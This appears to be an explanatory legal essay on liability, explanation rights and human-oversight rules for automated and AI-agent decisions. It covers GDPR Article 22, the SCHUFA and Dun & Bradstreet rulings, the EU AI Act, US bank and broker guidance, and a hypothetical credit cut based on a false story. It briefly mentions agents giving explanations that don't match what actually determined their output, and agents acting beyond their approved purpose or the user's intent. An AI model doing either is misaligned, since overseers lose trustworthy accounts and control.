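In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline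 had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

This was a small claim, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement to a customer rather than a decision about a customer. But the argument that a program is responsible for itself is unlikely to succeed in other courts either, because a program is not a legal person that a customer can sue.

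### When a machine's output counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. It covers only decisions that affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of credit can. Article 22 allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person has the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

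Read literally, "solely" would let a firm avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells this score to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it would not disclose the weights it used. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because the lender did.

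The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, the customer would have to ask the lender for reasons, but the lender often doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

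According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), the CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA's scores could still be lawful if an exception applied. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

The judgment brings the legal meaning of "decision" closer to real authority than to formal authority. It sets no percentage, so it is unclear how often a lender must depart from a score before the lender no longer draws strongly on it. The case concerned a score that one company sold to another. A bank whose loan officer approves nearly everything the bank's own agent recommends is in a similar position, but the court did not rule on that situation.

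The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that allow most significant automated decisions, provided that the firm tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Approval by someone who hasn't reviewed the case probably wouldn't qualify, but the Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

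### What the firm has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the details it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

In its ruling on her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because the person must be able to understand the explanation well enough to contest the decision. The agency must provide such an explanation however complex its system is. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how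 far different data about them would have changed the result. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

It is difficult to show what a language model "actually applied" in reaching a decision. A traditional credit score comes from a formula, so the lender can calculate how the score would have changed if the customer had earned more. An agent can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match what determined its answer. Wang's tests raised the same doubt about trading agents that cited the news.

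A lender could test the explanation by rerunning the case with one fact changed. If an agent refuses a loan in 19 of 20 runs when the file includes a news story, but in 2 of 20 when it doesn't, the lender has good evidence that the story mattered. If the agent refuses in 19 of 20 runs either way, an explanation that cites the story as the reason is wrong. The CJEU has not ruled on whether such a test would be enough for a system whose answers vary from run to run.

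### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists the main business uses that count as high-risk. They include recruiting and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The employment category also covers promotion, monitoring, task allocation and dismissal (Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The credit category covers only natural persons, so it excludes companies' credit ratings.

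Most of the uses described so far are not high-risk under the Act. Annex III does not list trading shares, screening companies for an investment fund, estimating house prices, ordering stock, paying refunds or ranking sales leads. Since 2 August 2026, however, customer-service chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. A separate EU directive, MiFID II, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls and trading limits, and to be able to cancel all of a program's open orders in an emergency.

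For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act (the amended text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)) requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. To the extent that this is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
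- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither that article nor Article 14, on human oversight, requires a person to approve each decision, although two people must normally confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems. The articles also set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A firm could therefore satisfy much of Article 14 on paper with reviewers who miss a large share of the mistakes.

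These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's language model with a newer one, as firms often do, counts as a significant change.

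Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a person made the final decision. The person affected can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

California has a 2026 law on employers who let AI alone decide to dismiss someone. The dismissal at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco would be a poor test of such a law because people approved it. It would be harder to tell whether AI alone had made the decision if a manager approved fifty dismissals in ten minutes.

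### Guidance for banks and brokers

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models such as credit scores, with a revised version, SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, summarises the changes in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of the law.

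The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's statistical credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the news and changes credit limits. The regulators leave each bank to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems from its general risk management.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything federal agencies used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC (2026) bases its approach on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can make payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

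According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC also expects human reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does, and warns that clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that an action outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

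The framework creates no new enforceable duties and guides only the OCC's examiners. Banks that answer mainly to the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have no equivalent document, although both agencies have been asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny* (2026).

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that their results become hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to involve a person, how to record agents' actions and how to restrict them. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses.

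The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in 2025. Its examiners have since made firms' supervision of AI one of their priorities. An older SEC rule requires brokers that provide access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker, not the customer's agent, must control these checks. They would stop an order for a million shares that was meant to be for a thousand, but not a normal-sized order based on a false story.

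British regulators mostly rely on rules that apply to all technology. The Bank of England's principles for model risk, in force since May 2024, cover banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They require a named senior manager to be responsible for managing that risk. More generally, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can take action against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Buying the system from a supplier doesn't remove this duty. It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps when a firm uses an AI agent, and in January 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the FCA to explain this by the end of the year.

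### A credit limit cut because of a false story

Suppose a small wholesaler can borrow up to $100,000. Its lender's AI agent reads in a local newspaper that the owner is under investigation for fraud, and immediately lowers the limit to $20,000. The reporter had confused the owner with someone of the same name. Before the newspaper corrects the story, the wholesaler has to turn down a purchase that would have made it $30,000.

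If the wholesaler is a sole trader in the EU, the business and its owner are the same person in law, so the GDPR applies. Losing $80,000 of credit is probably significant enough for Article 22. The lender has to explain the decision, let the owner contest it and have a person review it. A useful explanation would identify the report about a fraud investigation as the reason the limit fell, because the owner could then prove that the report was about someone else. He would have nothing to contest if the lender told him only that "our system detected increased risk".

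If the wholesaler is a limited company, it has no such rights, because the GDPR protects people. The owner can still ask what data the lender holds about him and have mistakes corrected. The law is unsettled on whether he can also contest the cut in his company's credit limit. His argument would be stronger if he had personally guaranteed the loan, because the lender's decision could then affect his own finances. The AI Act will also distinguish between people and companies from December 2027, when an agent that assesses sole traders for credit will be high-risk but one that assesses only companies will not.

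In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects companies. Lowering one customer's limit on an existing account is normally an "adverse action", unless it responds to inactivity or missed payments on that account. If the wholesaler's revenue is $1 million a year or less, the lender has 30 days to notify it of the decision and either give reasons or explain that the wholesaler can ask for them. A larger company generally has to request the reasons in writing. The reasons must be specific, so citing internal policy or a low score is not enough. A notice can accurately describe the lender's reason even if the news story behind that reason was false.

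The wholesaler's right to an explanation does not guarantee compensation for the $30,000. Much depends on the loan agreement. If it lets the lender lower the limit at any time for any reason, the cut may not be a breach of contract, however poor the evidence. If it requires a real deterioration in the borrower's finances, a false story does not meet that condition. For agreements between these extremes, the result depends on how courts treat the lender's discretion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an employer with a discretion under a contract had to use a rational process and consider the relevant facts. An English court might apply this to a lender's agent that never checked whether the story was about the right person, but lawyers would dispute whether the principle covers a lender's right to reduce credit.

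In the EU, a sole trader has another possible claim. The GDPR requires firms to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The lender would escape liability if it proved it was in no way responsible. It would probably blame the newspaper, and the trader would reply that the lender chose to act on a single unconfirmed report. The trader's argument is strong because a lender could usually have spent a day checking. But no settled rule determines how many sources an agent must consult before it cuts someone's credit.

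The newspaper may be liable for defamation, but the wholesaler would have to meet the local conditions for such a claim, which in the United States include some fault by the publisher, and show that the story caused the lost purchase. The wholesaler has a weaker claim against the lender's supplier, because the two have no contract and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers harms to individuals, such as injury and damage to personal property, not a business's lost profit. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. The lender may recover from the supplier some of what it pays out, if their contract provides for it.

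In the UK, the wholesaler could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which accepts many complaints from small businesses about lenders. The ombudsman decides cases by what is fair and reasonable, so the wholesaler may have a better chance there than in court.

A different design could change who has to explain the decision. Suppose the lender's agent buys a daily risk score for each sole trader from a news analytics company instead of reading the newspaper itself, and almost always cuts the limit when the score rises. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the analytics company may be making the decision, and a trader whose limit is cut could demand an explanation from it as well as from the lender. No court has applied the judgment to news scores in a ruling as prominent as SCHUFA, so such companies can't be sure whether it covers them.

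If the lender is an American national bank, its examiners will also want to know whether other customers were affected. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC gives "real-time credit decisioning" as an example of its most critical tier. The OCC suggests that after a mistake a bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent confirm that it has put things right. Here, the bank would have to search for other borrowers whose limits the agent cut because of mistaken identity. It can do this only if it kept the stories the agent read, the instructions the agent followed and a record of the changes the agent made.
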